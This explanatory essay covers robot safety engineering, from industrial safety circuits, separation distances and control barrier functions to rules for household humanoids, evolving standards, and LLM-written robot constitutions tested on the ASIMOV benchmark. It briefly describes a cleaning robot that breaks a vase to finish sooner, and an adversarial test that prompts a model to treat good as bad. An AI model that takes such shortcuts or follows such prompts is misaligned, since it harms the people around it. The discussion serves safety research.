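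The safety stop does not depend on the robot's main controller, so the arm will stop even if the controller's program has crashed or is commanding full speed. Speed limits work in a similar way. While a programmer teaches the arm at reduced speed, a safety function monitors the speed and stops the arm if it exceeds 250 mm/s, whatever the program commands. The safety circuits may share a cabinet with the main controller, but they have to keep working when the controller fails.

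How reliable a safety function must be depends on the robot. According to Hartmann and colleagues, most industrial robots need safety functions that meet performance level d of the standard ISO 13849-1, which requires fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average. Level b, which requires fewer than one per 100,000 hours, is enough for a robot whose arm weighs at most 10 kg, pushes with at most 50 N and moves no faster than 250 mm/s.

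Demonstrating level d with trials alone would take 3 million hours without a dangerous failure, by the rule of three over n, or about 340 years on one machine. Engineers instead calculate the dangerous failure rate from the failure rates of the components, the share of faults that the circuit detects itself, and the chance that one event disables both channels. They can do this because a gate switch and two relays can fail in only a few ways. Engineers have no comparable list of the ways a neural network with billions of parameters can fail.

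The chance of a shared failure matters more than it might seem. Suppose each channel has a 1 in 10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and the circuit finds any single fault by the next day. If the failures are independent, both channels fail on the same day with a probability of

(1/10,000)² = 1 in 100 million.

But if 2% of failures have a cause that affects both channels, such as water in the switch, the probability that both fail from a shared cause is 0.02 × 1/10,000, or 1 in 500,000. Shared causes are then 200 times as likely as coincidence to make both channels fail, so adding a third identical switch would hardly help.

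*The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by KEBA, which sells safety controls, reports that ISO no longer requires the traditional two-channel design if the calculated failure rate is low enough. This gives manufacturers more freedom, but makes safety depend more on the calculation being right.

A learned controller can work within the same arrangement. Jayaraj (2026) points out in *Robotics will not have a clean Llama moment* that a robot policy's output reaches the motors through a local controller, within the cell's safety envelope. If a VLA replaced the welding arm's stored path, the gate would still stop the arm.

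### How far away a person must be

Some robots work without a fence. A sensor measures the distance to the nearest person, and a safety function slows or stops the robot when the person comes too close. This method is called speed and separation monitoring. The protective separation distance, as *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance between a Human and a Robot* defines it, is the smallest distance at which the robot can still stop before it hits somebody. The formula is

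S = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r.

- S_h is how far the person travels while the robot reacts and stops.
- S_r is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake.
- S_s is the robot's stopping distance.
- C allows for how far a hand or arm can reach into the monitored area before the sensor detects it.
- Z_d and Z_r allow for errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

If no sensor measures the person's speed, the engineers assume that the person is walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s. Suppose the robot moves at 1 m/s, takes 0.1 s to react, and then needs 0.3 s to stop. The person travels 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 m in that time. The robot travels 0.10 m before it brakes and 0.15 m while it brakes. With 0.20 m for the three margins, the distance is

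S = 0.64 + 0.10 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 1.09 m.

The person's own movement makes up more than half of this. A slower robot may come closer mainly because it stops sooner, which leaves the person less time to approach. The table assumes the same reaction time and braking force at every speed.

| Robot speed | Person's travel | Robot's travel before braking | Stopping distance | Margins | Required distance |
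|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 m/s | 0.40 m | 0.05 m | 0.04 m | 0.20 m | 0.69 m |
| 1.0 m/s | 0.64 m | 0.10 m | 0.15 m | 0.20 m | 1.09 m |
| 2.0 m/s | 1.12 m | 0.20 m | 0.60 m | 0.20 m | 2.12 m |

Engineers often divide the floor into three zones, as *A Safety-Aware Kinodynamic Architecture for Human-Robot Collaboration* (2021) describes. The robot runs at full speed while people are in the outer zone, slows down when somebody enters the middle one, and stops when somebody enters the inner one.

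The calculated distance is accurate only if the times and distances used to calculate it are accurate. *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021) calculates 0.236 m for a UR10e arm moving at 5 m/s, before adding the reach and position margins for the person. The calculation assumes that the arm reacts in 4 milliseconds, then stops in 100 milliseconds over 50 mm. But an arm that brakes evenly from 5 m/s in 100 milliseconds covers 250 mm, so the result looks too small by about 0.2 m. The 4-millisecond reaction time also covers only two cycles of the arm's control loop, which leaves no time for a sensor to detect the person.

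Sensor delay adds a lot to the required distance. With the 0.6 seconds that π0.7 may take to respond to a change in its images, the distance in the main example would rise from 1.09 m to 2.39 m. This is one reason to give a safety function its own fast sensor instead of relying on the cameras that guide the task.

That sensor can be very simple. A laser scanner measures how far away something is without identifying it, so the robot slows down for a trolley as well as for a person. In *Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework*, Bricher and Müller (2025) tried to avoid such unnecessary slowdowns by using neural networks to find people and individual body parts in camera images. This shortened the robot's work cycle by up to 15% compared with conventional safety technology. They stress that theirs isn't a certified safety system. To certify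 one, engineers would have to establish its worst-case response time, including when hardware fails. The delay was longest when a person appeared just after the camera had captured an image, because the computer then had to do most of the processing twice. The simpler sensor is often the better choice, because stopping for a trolley delays the robot by only a few seconds, while a person whom the network misses could be badly hurt.

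### When contact is allowed

Some jobs need a person's hands within reach of the moving arm, as when a worker holds a part while the robot drives in a screw. Separation monitoring would keep stopping the robot during such work. The alternative, power and force limiting, permits contact but limits how hard the robot can hit or press.

ISO distinguishes two kinds of contact. In transient contact, the arm bumps into someone who can move away, and the force rises and falls quickly. In quasi-static contact, the arm traps a body part against something, and the force remains after the arm has stopped. ISO lists force and pressure limits for both kinds of contact across 29 body regions. It sets these limits at the onset of pain, which is stricter than a ban on injury.

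Most of the limits began as estimates. In *A Statistical Model to Determine Biomechanical Limits for Physically Safe Interactions*, Behrens, Pliske and colleagues (2022) call them preliminary because they rest on unverified data from a survey of earlier literature. They measured pain thresholds in 112 people at 28 places on the body. For impacts, they swung a weighted pendulum a little faster each time until the person reported slight pain. For pinching, they turned a crank that pressed a block against the skin, and the person released it with a switch. They didn't test the muscle at the side of the neck because doctors warned that a blow there could affect nerves needed for essential functions.

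To choose the speed of the pendulum, Behrens and colleagues used a simple model in which the body acts as a spring. The peak force is then

F ≈ v√(mc),

where v is the speed of impact, m is the moving mass, and c is the stiffness of the body part. Suppose m = 10 kg and c = 25,000 N/m. Then √(mc) = 500, and a limit of 150 N allows a speed of 0.3 m/s. A robot with four times the moving mass would have to move at half that speed. These numbers are only for illustration, and real tissue is more complicated than a spring, but the formula shows how engineers convert a limit on pain into a limit on speed. A safety function can then enforce the speed limit without knowing anything about pain.

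The limits are still uncertain. Pain thresholds in some body regions differed between men and women, so a limit based mainly on one sex may not suit the other. *Evaluation of force pain thresholds to ensure collision safety*, which tested 37 people, found that results varied considerably between studies because researchers had used different contact conditions. The 2025 edition requires integrators to measure the forces and pressures in their own application instead of relying on a calculation.

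Force limits also make robots slow. Hartmann and colleagues expect that separation monitoring or a traditional fence will often be better for jobs that require higher speeds.

### Adjusting the robot's commands

A stop signal does nothing until the person is too close, and then it interrupts the job. Control barrier functions allow the robot to keep working while a program called a safety filter changes its commands only as much as safety requires.

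Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, explain the mathematics. Engineers first choose a function h(x) of the robot's state x that is positive when the state is safe and zero at the limit. The safe set contains all states with h(x) ≥ 0. The filter then enforces the condition

dh/dt ≥ −αh,

where α is a positive constant. The value of h may fall, but it must fall more slowly as it approaches zero. If it falls as fast as the condition allows, then h(t) = h(0)e^(−αt), which gets ever closer to zero without reaching it. A robot that starts in the safe set therefore stays there.

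At every moment, the filter takes the command k(x) from the main controller and looks for the nearest command u that meets the condition:

minimise ½‖u − k(x)‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh.

If the original command already meets the condition, the filter doesn't change it. A computer can solve this problem quickly enough to run in the control loop. The filter doesn't depend on how the main controller chose its command, so the same method works for a stored path or a neural network.

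Suppose a robot must stay at least 0.4 m from a person who is standing still. With d for the distance between them, h = d − 0.4. At d = 1.0 m, h is 0.6 m. If the robot approaches at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, and with α = 1 per second the condition becomes

−v ≥ −1 × 0.6, so v ≤ 0.6 m/s.

The filter reduces a command of 1.0 m/s to 0.6 m/s but doesn't change a command of 0.3 m/s. The limit falls to 0.3 m/s at a distance of 0.7 m and to 0.1 m/s at 0.5 m. A robot that always moves as fast as the filter allows would be 0.62 m from the person after one second and 0.43 m after three.

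The guarantee covers only what is in the model. If the person walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s, then dh/dt = −v − 1.6, and at 1.0 m the condition requires v ≤ −1.0 m/s, so the robot would have to back away at 1 m/s or faster. If it has a wall behind it, no available command meets the condition.

Engineers also have to choose α to suit the brakes and the sensor as well as the equation. With α = 2, the filter allows 1.2 m/s at a distance of 1.0 m, and the proof for a stationary person still holds. But with the reaction time, braking and margins used above, a robot at that speed needs a separation of 1.27 m, so it might not stop in time if the person stepped forward. With α = 1, the filter's speed limit satisfies the separation rule at every distance from 0.4 m to 1.0 m.

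There are other practical difficulties:

- The example treats the robot's speed as the command. A real motor receives a torque, which changes the speed only gradually, so h has to include the speed as well as the distance. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes cases in which no command can enforce the condition, because the command has no direct effect on the rate at which h changes.
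- When unmodelled disturbances push the robot around, the filter may only keep it within a somewhat larger set, as *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) shows. Engineers can leave a margin for this if they know how large the disturbances can be.
- The robot can get stuck. If its goal is directly behind the person, the filter may hold it at 0.4 m indefinitely, even though there is room to go round. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) analyses such unwanted resting points, and also filtered systems that circle forever or drift away without limit.

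Getting stuck is mainly a nuisance, since a stuck robot is still safe. The filter doesn't replace the separate safety circuits, because it usually runs on an ordinary computer that can crash. Its main benefit is that the robot needs fewer emergency stops.

### Four conditions

These methods work for narrow robots because four conditions hold, at least approximately. First, engineers can list the hazards. A welding cell has one arm, one torch and a few kinds of part, and the people in it are trained. ISO defines the industrial environment as a workplace that excludes the public and admits only working adults, so the engineers don't have to consider what a toddler might do. ISO 10218 doesn't apply to household robots, and ISO 12100 leaves out harm to pets and property, which shortens the list further.

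The second condition is that sensors can measure the quantities in the rules. Distance, speed, force and the position of a gate all have units, and an engineer can test how accurately and how quickly a sensor measures them. None of the rules depends on what an object is for or what a person wants.

Third, the robot needs a safe state, a condition it can enter to end the hazard. For a welding arm, this is usually standing still with the power cut. An unpowered arm could sag under its own weight, so the 2025 edition requires it to hold a safe position when the power fails. ISO also has requirements for moving the arm without drive power, so that colleagues can free somebody whose hand is trapped under it. Cutting the power isn't a safe state for a robot that has to balance on two legs.

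The last condition, that the use doesn't change, is the easiest to break without noticing. Jayaraj, who manages hardware engineering at a company that makes farm robots, uses the term "site drift" for the growing difference between a robot as it passed its acceptance test and the same robot at work months later. Cameras shift, grippers wear and fixtures move. His main concern is lost production, but the same changes can invalidate a safety calculation. If a heavier gripper increases the arm's stopping time from 0.3 to 0.4 seconds, the required separation in the example rises from 1.09 m to 1.30 m. A scanner still set to 1.09 m would then trigger the stop about 20 cm too late, even though every component was working as designed.

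## Which of these rules still work when tasks and places are not fixed?

Suppose a family buys a humanoid robot to cook and clean. Its makers can cap the speed of every joint, and a limit of 250 mm/s means the same in a kitchen as in a factory. But the makers don't know what the kitchen will look like, what the family will ask for or who will be in the room, so each of the four conditions that make a welding cell safe is in doubt.

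### Hazards that come with the task

A humanoid's hazards, unlike those of a welding cell, change with whatever it picks up. A movement that is fairly harmless when the robot holds a towel could badly injure someone when it holds a knife or a pan of oil at 180°C. The hazards also depend on the situation. Pulling a blanket off a sofa is ordinary tidying, but it could hurt a child asleep under the blanket.

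A designer could list the types of hazard in an afternoon: sharp, hot, heavy, slippery, poisonous or electrically live objects. It is harder to predict where those hazards will occur. With 200 objects, 20 actions and ten situations, such as "a toddler is on the floor", there are 40,000 combinations. Most are harmless, but the dangerous ones don't always look dangerous. Bleach is safe in a closed bottle, but gives off poisonous gas if the robot mixes it with an acidic cleaner. Engineers identify the dangerous combinations for a welding cell before the arm starts, but much of that work for a home has to happen while the robot is operating.

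The people around the robot are also different. Prather, in *The Future of Humanoid Standards*, argues that existing standards suit static, isolated machines and overlook untrained users. A factory can train everyone who enters the robot's cell, but a home may have visitors who are too young to train, such as a three-year-old.

### Distance and force in a kitchen

Physical safety rules carry over best, because a sensor can measure distance or force in any building. But engineers designed many of these rules for places where the robot can keep away from everything except its workpiece.

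In the earlier example, a robot moving at 1 m/s had to stay 1.09 m from people. If it stands in the middle of a kitchen 2.5 m wide, almost anyone who walks past will make it slow down or stop. A scanner that can't identify what it detects is also less useful in a home. A household robot has to approach and touch sofas, doors and laundry, so it must be able to tell a heap of blankets from one with a child underneath.

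Force limits allow the robot to work near people, but a limit that suits a padded arm doesn't suit a knife, because the same force produces more pressure over a smaller area. A force of 10 N produces a pressure of 0.1 N/mm² over 1 cm² of a rubber fingertip, but 10 N/mm², 100 times as much, over 1 mm² of a blade's edge. Force limits also don't prevent burns from hot oil.

Engineers could make the limits depend on what the robot is holding. For example, a robot holding a blade might have to move at no more than 0.1 m/s and stay at least 1 m from people. A conventional program can enforce both numbers, but the robot has to recognise the blade first. If it mistakes a paring knife for a spoon, the program will enforce the limits for a spoon.

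### When the robot needs power to stand

If somebody cuts the power to a humanoid on two legs, it falls over. Suppose that it is 1.7 m tall, weighs 60 kg and falls like a stiff, uniform rod. Its centre of mass drops by 0.85 m, which releases

mgh = 60 × 9.81 × 0.85 ≈ 500 J,

and its head hits the floor at √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7) ≈ 7 m/s. For comparison, a 10 kg arm moving at 250 mm/s has ½ × 10 × 0.25² ≈ 0.3 J of energy. Cutting the power to stop that arm could therefore release about 1,600 times as much energy as the arm had. A real robot would fold at the joints and might hit the floor more gently, but it could still crush a toddler.

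A safer stop would keep the motors on while the robot puts down the pan and kneels, and only then cut the power. This requires a few seconds, enough battery charge and a working balance controller, whereas a welding arm's safety stop can work without a controller. The best way to stop also depends on where the robot is, because kneeling is a bad idea on stairs. A wheeled base that stays upright without power avoids most of these problems, but it can't climb stairs.

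*Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), the Machinery Regulation, allows a controlled stop. It requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and to trigger protective movements where necessary. But it also requires that a power failure not create a hazard or make the machine drop what it is holding, so a humanoid would need backup power.

ISO is writing a standard, ISO 25785-1, for industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. According to ISO's proposal for the project, existing standards leave a gap because the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 doesn't cover the risks of a robot that moves around, and the service-robot standard, ISO 13482, doesn't apply in factories.

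In ZDNet Korea's *"휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, Carole Franklin of the American trade association A3 says the industry found it hard to agree on what a humanoid is. The ISO committee therefore grouped the robots by a hazard they share, which is that they can fall over when the power fails. Its standard was still a committee draft in June 2026, and the more than 120 experts from 17 countries working on it aim to publish it around May 2028. It will cover only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't apply in homes.

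ISO 13482 covers personal robots, and ISO is replacing the 2014 edition. The revision entered its final approval phase on 24 July 2025, according to the Institute for Standardization of Serbia's *ISO/FDIS 13482*, and was still in that phase in June 2026. IEEE Spectrum's *Home robot safety is all about relationships* (2026) reports that the draft covers hazard identification, risk assessment and different uses, but sets no limits and proposes no test methods. Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, considers this a serious gap. A general standard can reasonably leave some limits to more specific standards, as ISO 12100 does. But without agreed tests, two manufacturers could assess the same hazard differently, and a family could not compare their robots.

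Other standards are still being drafted. ISO has a working draft of requirements common to industrial and service robots, which notes that people of any age or ability may use service robots. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots by 2028* (2026) describes a draft plan that includes standards for safety governance and for grading what humanoids can do. The plan's proposed requirements for industrial use cover structured and semi-structured places, which are easier for a robot than a family kitchen. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less attention to standards and to social and ethical questions.

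### A task with no fixed definition

The remaining condition, that the use doesn't change, conflicts with the purpose of a general-purpose robot. The European Union's Machinery Regulation is nevertheless designed to preserve it. From 20 January 2027, a control system with "self-evolving" behaviour must never take a machine beyond its "defined task and movement space". The machine must also be correctable at all times. Neither the machine nor its operators may change its settings in ways that could create a hazard, even while it is learning.

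These requirements suit a welding cell, where the task is to weld one seam and the movement space ends at the fence. *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework* (Mahler, 2024) points out that users often choose a robot's tasks and where it works, and keep changing both. A software update or a new hand may also expand what the robot can do. The paper leaves these problems to future standards. For now, a manufacturer could define the task as "household chores" and the space as "the home", but that would restrict almost nothing. Listing 20 chores would be a real restriction, but it would make the robot much less general.

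The regulation is stricter about machine learning in safety functions, where an outside body must assess any self-evolving system. The European Union explains that such systems can make harm more likely and more severe, partly because they are opaque and depend on data. The requirement covers only the safety function, not the whole controller. If a conventional safety circuit supervises a VLA's movements, the VLA wouldn't need this assessment, but a self-evolving network that detects children and stops the robot would.

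This makes sense when a simple circuit can detect the hazard. But it may encourage manufacturers to keep learned recognition out of their safety functions, even for hazards that only recognition can detect, such as a knife in the robot's hand.

It is also unclear which networks count as self-evolving. The regulation exempts software "incapable of learning or evolving" from the outside assessment, which might seem to include a network whose parameters are fixed after training. Intertek's *Self-evolving behaviour in machinery* argues that such a network may still count as self-evolving if its training taught it to respond flexibly to new inputs. Intertek sells certification and its reading isn't law, but under that reading most of the robot models in use would count.

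A home humanoid may fall outside the regulation, which excludes household appliances that come under EU rules for low-voltage or radio equipment. The text doesn't make clear whether a robot that fries eggs and carries laundry counts as such an appliance. Osborne Clarke's *The regulation of consumer robotics* (2026) lists separate EU rules on consumer product safety, liability and cybersecurity, which would still apply.

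The law is also still changing. According to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an amendment that took effect in July 2026 will move the EU's requirements for high-risk AI in machines from the AI Act into the Machinery Regulation. The European Commission has until 2 August 2028 to move them, more than 18 months after the Machinery Regulation begins to apply.

### Why rules about meaning stay unfinished

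A standard can specify the force of a robot's arm, but a home robot also needs semantic safety rules such as "keep medicine away from children". Long before robots could follow such rules, computer scientists and legal philosophers described how hard it is to make them complete.

A rule that included every requirement would be almost impossible to use, because somebody can always think of another. John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, called this the qualification problem in his 1980 paper *Circumscription*. His example was crossing a river in a rowing boat, which requires oars and rowlocks that are unbroken and fit each other. In a home, a rule to put medicine in a high cupboard keeps it away from a child, unless there is a chair next to the counter, the cupboard door doesn't close, or the child is tall. The rule may also be wrong for some medicines, such as an inhaler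 that the child needs at night.

McCarthy proposed that a program should assume that things are normal unless it has evidence that they aren't:

in the high cupboard ∧ ¬abnormal → out of the child's reach.

(∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not".) This keeps the rule short, but the word "abnormal" now stands for exceptions that the rule doesn't list. A robot that overlooks the chair will treat the situation as normal and leave the medicine within reach.

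The frame problem concerns what an action leaves unchanged. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noted in 1969 that a program with n actions and m changeable facts might need n × m statements about what stays the same, or 100,000 statements for 100 actions and 1,000 facts. Logicians have since found compact solutions, which state that a fact persists unless an action changes it. But somebody still has to know what each action changes. For example, moving a chair changes its position, and in some kitchens it also lets a child reach the medicine.

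*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (1958), by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, describes a different difficulty. A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly applies to cars, but it is unclear whether it applies to bicycles, roller skates or toy cars. Hart called the settled cases the rule's core and the debatable ones its "penumbra". Lon Fuller replied that even the core depends on the purpose of the rule. A working military truck mounted on a pedestal as a memorial is still a vehicle, but the rule was probably not meant to exclude it.

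Better sensors wouldn't resolve Hart's cases, because a person can know everything about a toy car and still not know whether the rule covers it. To apply the rule "keep knives away from children", somebody has to decide whether a butter knife counts as a knife and whether a 15-year-old learning to cook counts as a child. Each family could answer these questions for itself, but a manufacturer can't do so for all of them in advance.

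*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) brought several of these problems together in the example of a cleaning robot. The robot might knock over a vase because that lets it finish sooner, and nobody can list everything it should leave alone. One remedy is to penalise any unnecessary change. A simple version of the score is

R = task reward − λ·d(s, s₀),

where s is the state of the room after the robot's action, s₀ is the state it would have been in if the robot had done nothing, d measures the difference, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

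Choosing d is the difficult part. If d counts changed objects, breaking a vase adds the same penalty as moving a cup to the sink. If d gives the vase more weight, somebody has to specify how much people care about each object. Making λ very large doesn't help, because the robot then gets the best score by doing nothing. "Doing nothing" also has to be defined for a balancing robot, which must keep its motors running to stand still.

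### Asimov's laws

Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, from his 1942 story *Runaround*, show what a robot needs to know to follow a very general rule. A robot may not injure a person or, through inaction, allow a person to come to harm. It must obey people's orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the other two.

To follow Asimov's first law, a robot has to recognise people, predict what will happen to them, and decide what counts as harm. An insulin injection hurts, for example, but withholding one from someone who needs it does more harm. The clause about inaction is even more demanding, because a robot that is washing the dishes could be checking the smoke alarm or taking a cigarette away from its owner instead. If it takes the clause literally, it may never finish the dishes. The second law doesn't rank the people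 who give orders, so a toddler's order has the same authority as a parent's.

In Asimov's story, a robot sent to fetch selenium from a pool keeps circling it, because the robot moves closer to obey the order and moves away to protect itself. The safety filters described earlier can leave a robot circling in a similar way.

The European Parliament cited Asimov's laws in a 2017 resolution on robots. According to Mahler, it treated them as rules for the people who design, produce and operate robots, because nobody can convert them into machine code. Developers can now give a language model the laws in words, which avoids part of this problem, but the model still has to work out what they require in a particular kitchen.

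Robin Murphy and David Woods proposed three alternative laws in *Beyond Asimov* (2009). First, people may not deploy a robot unless the whole system of people and robots meets the highest legal and professional standards of safety and ethics. Second, a robot must respond to people as appropriate for their roles. Third, it must have enough autonomy to protect itself, as long as it can transfer control smoothly to others and respects the first two laws.

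Requiring manufacturers to meet a standard is a better starting point than requiring robots to prevent every harm, because an inspector can check only the first. Still, the standards for home robots that must balance to stay upright are unfinished, and a robot must still be able to tell a child, a visitor and an owner apart if it is to treat them differently. A smooth transfer of control also requires somebody who can take over. A hospital may have a trained operator nearby, but the only people in a home may be a child and a sleeping grandparent.

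The table compares rules by what the robot has to perceive and how well a developer can verify them.

| Type of rule | Example | What the robot must perceive | Can a developer verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on the body | No joint moves faster than a set speed | Its own joint speeds | Yes, by measurement and analysis of the safety circuit |
| Zone | Stay out of the nursery | Its own position | Mostly, if the map is correct |
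| Distance | Stop if anything is too close | Distance, but not what the thing is | Yes, for a certified sensor, but it stops the robot often in a small room |
| Contact | Press no harder than a set force | Force, and sometimes the body part touched | Yes for the bare arm, but not for everything it might hold |
| Controlled stop | Kneel before cutting the power | Balance, the floor, nearby people and what it is holding | Partly, by testing on representative floors and loads |
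| Limit that depends on an object | Move slowly with a blade | Whether the object is a blade | The speed limit yes, the recognition only by sampling |
| Specific semantic rule | Keep medicine away from children | Medicine, children, and what each child can reach | Only by sampling, and people may disagree about some cases |
| General semantic rule | Do not harm people | Any harm that might follow from acting or not acting | No, because there is no complete set of cases to sample |

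### Does a general robot need "do not harm"?

A welding arm can't apply the rule "do not harm people", because its controller has no representation of people or harm. But it hardly needs to, since engineers have already turned the rule into a fence, a gate switch and a speed limit for that cell. The makers of a general-purpose robot can't fully do this, because they don't know every task it will do or every place it will work. The robot therefore needs some rules that refer directly to harm, and it can follow them only as well as it recognises harm.

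This argument needs adjusting, because the need for recognition depends on the setting as well as the number of tasks. A driverless taxi does only one job, but it has to recognise children, ambulances and a police officer directing traffic. A robot that does hundreds of jobs behind a fence needs to recognise much less. More varied tasks still make recognition harder, because they bring more tools and materials into reach. The argument is therefore about how open the robot's operating domain is, and a robot that is general in both its tasks and its places has the most open domain.

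A robot can prevent some harms without recognising them. A light, padded arm that moves slowly is unlikely to injure someone it bumps into, even if its controller can't tell a person from a door. Recognition matters for hazards that limits on speed, force and distance don't cover, such as burns, poisoning and the wrong dose of a medicine.

For those hazards, a robot must respond correctly as well as recognise the danger. It may recognise a child's hand above the hot pan, for example, but respond too late. Suppose a robot recognises 95% of the hazards, chooses the right response to 95% of the ones it recognises, and carries out 95% of those responses correctly. It then handles 0.95³, or about 86%, of the hazards.

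Some of the abilities that make a robot general also help it follow safety rules. A robot that can obey "put the medicine in the high cupboard" must be able to find the medicine, which a welding arm can't do. But finding an object is easier than predicting harm. A robot may correctly identify peanut butter and still spread it on a sandwich for a guest whose allergy nobody has mentioned.

People also follow incomplete rules. Parents don't give a babysitter a full list of hazards, and they accept that the babysitter will miss some. An incomplete set of rules doesn't by itself justify keeping robots out of homes. But parents can assume a babysitter knows that a quiet toddler may be doing something unsafe, while a robot might fold thousands of shirts perfectly and still fail to recognize that risk. A babysitter's mistake also usually affects one family, while a fault in a robot model can recur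 in every home with the same version, though the developer can correct it in all of them with one update.

### Ways to need less understanding

One option is to limit the robot to approved tasks. The manufacturer could test the robot on folding laundry and collecting toys, but forbid anything that involves blades, heat or carrying people. Of the 14 jobs that Rivière and Denain graded, this would rule out cooking, carrying a person, and the part of kitchen cleaning that involves knives and hot pans. The loss of usefulness is fairly small today, because household robots are better at laundry and tidying than at cooking, but it will grow as they learn to do more.

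A list of approved tasks doesn't fix the setting, however, since a child can be asleep under the laundry. The tasks can also interact. Mopping a floor and carrying dishes may each be safe, but carrying dishes across a wet floor is not. A list of 20 tasks contains 190 pairs. The robot also has to decide whether a request is on the list. "Cut the labels off these shirts" might count as laundry, but it requires scissors. A menu of buttons avoids this ambiguity but rules out spoken requests and any chore that isn't on the menu.

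The manufacturer could instead cap the robot's speed, weight and force. An industrial robot is allowed less reliable safety functions if its arm weighs no more than 10 kg, its force is at most 50 N and its speed is at most 250 mm/s. A force of 50 N can lift about 5 kg, so a robot under the same limits could carry plates but not a basket of wet washing or a large pot full of water. If the speed limit also applied to the base, the 40 m that Sunday's robot travelled while clearing a table would take 160 seconds, compared with 40 seconds at 1 m/s.

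Many owners would accept a slow robot that tidies while they are at work. The loss of strength is more serious, because older people and people with disabilities may want a robot mainly to lift things they can't. The caps are still worth having, because a developer can verify them without knowing what the robot will do. But they mostly protect people from collisions, and a robot that obeys all of them can still put bleach in a drinking glass.

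The third option is to accept rules that cover most cases and have the robot ask a person about the rest. Societies already tolerate some risk from cars, ladders and kitchen knives. How well this works depends on how reliably the robot can identify which cases to ask about.

Suppose a home robot checks 200 actions a day, and one in 10,000 would hurt somebody. The check catches 99% of the harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones, and the robot asks the family to approve each flagged action. The family then gets about two false alarms a day and a real one about every 50 days. With about 100 false alarms for every real one, they may start approving every request without looking.

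The check also misses 1% of the harmful actions. In one home, it would miss one every 5,000 days, or about 14 years, which many families might accept. Across 10,000 homes, it would miss two a day. The developer could make the check more cautious, but the robot would then interrupt each family more often. Reducing both kinds of error requires a robot that is better at recognising harm.

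## Can a general robot follow safety rules given in words?

Language models already contain the information that bleach is poisonous and knives cut, so developers can write safety rules in ordinary sentences without defining "knife" or "child" in code. They can give these rules to a model together with a camera image and a proposed action. If the model classifies the action as breaking a rule, the robot doesn't carry it out. But the rules are still incomplete, and the check depends on what the model recognises in the image.

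### From AutoRT to generated rules

In January 2024, Google DeepMind presented AutoRT, a system that collected training data with a fleet of robots in office buildings. A vision-language model described what each robot's camera showed, and a language model suggested tasks. OODA Loop describes AutoRT's "Robot Constitution" as a set of safety prompts, modelled on Asimov's laws, that specified which tasks the language model should avoid. The rules excluded tasks that involved people, animals, sharp objects or electrical appliances. They also excluded tasks that required two arms, since the robots had only one.

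Such broad rules suited AutoRT because a robot that is only collecting data can skip any doubtful task. In a home, the same rules would forbid slicing bread, starting the dishwasher and handing somebody a cup. Google DeepMind also had the robots stop when the force on a joint exceeded a limit, and gave a supervisor within sight of them an off switch.

People wrote AutoRT's constitution by hand, and rare hazards are hard to cover that way. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) used AI models to write the rules instead. The process started with ordinary video frames that robots and people had recorded during everyday tasks. A vision-language model suggested a way to make each scene more dangerous, such as adding a small child next to the robot, and an image generator made the change.

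The first model then generated several situations that the new picture might show, with good, bad and neutral instructions for each. The situation matters because a demolition robot may have a good reason to pick up a chainsaw that a robot butler clearing the dinner table lacks. Finally, the model generated rules against the bad instructions, such as "I shall never point a running chainsaw at any living being" for the chainsaw picture.

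The researchers also had the model turn 338,265 injury reports from American emergency departments into questions for their benchmark, ASIMOV. One example is whether somebody slicing carrots should leave the guard off the slicer. The robot constitutions they tested contained only rules from the pictures, so the injury questions show whether those rules help with hazards from another source.

This process produces a long list of overlapping rules. The most successful way to shorten it was to go through the list and add a rule to the constitution only if it wasn't already covered and caused no ethical conflict.

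A model can also amend the rules by generating a situation in which a rule gives the wrong result, rewriting the rule to handle that situation, and repeating the process. Asimov's first law, for example, would stop a robot surgeon from making an incision, so the model added an exception for actions that minimise harm. This automates the search for McCarthy's exceptions, but it finds only those a language model can generate.

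### What 84.3% agreement means

Sermanet and colleagues measured how often a model agreed with people about whether an instruction was undesirable. Guessing would give about 50%. With the best constitution, the model averaged 84.3% across two tests. The first was an ordinary test. In the second, the researchers prompted the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, while still obeying its constitution. The second test shows how much guidance the rules provide, apart from the model's own common sense.

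| Rules given to Gemini 1.5 Pro | Length in characters | Ordinary test | Good and bad swapped | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 83.6% | 33.6% | 58.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 370 | 85.1% | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| Short "good person" constitution, amended once | 929 | 88.8% | 61.3% | 75.1% |
| 32 rules from science fiction, amended twice | 12,545 | 85.8% | 78.9% | 82.3% |
| 128 rules from pictures, amended ten times | 297,982 | 87.7% | 80.9% | 84.3% |

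In the ordinary test, the 128 rules raised agreement from 83.6% to 87.7%, which removed a quarter of the disagreements. This may overstate their effect, because the researchers compared 339 constitutions and the best of so many is likely to owe something to luck. The model without rules also answered a vaguer question, whether an instruction was desirable rather than whether it broke a rule. The short "good person" constitution did slightly better than the 128 rules in the ordinary test, so when the model was working as intended, detailed rules added little to its common sense.

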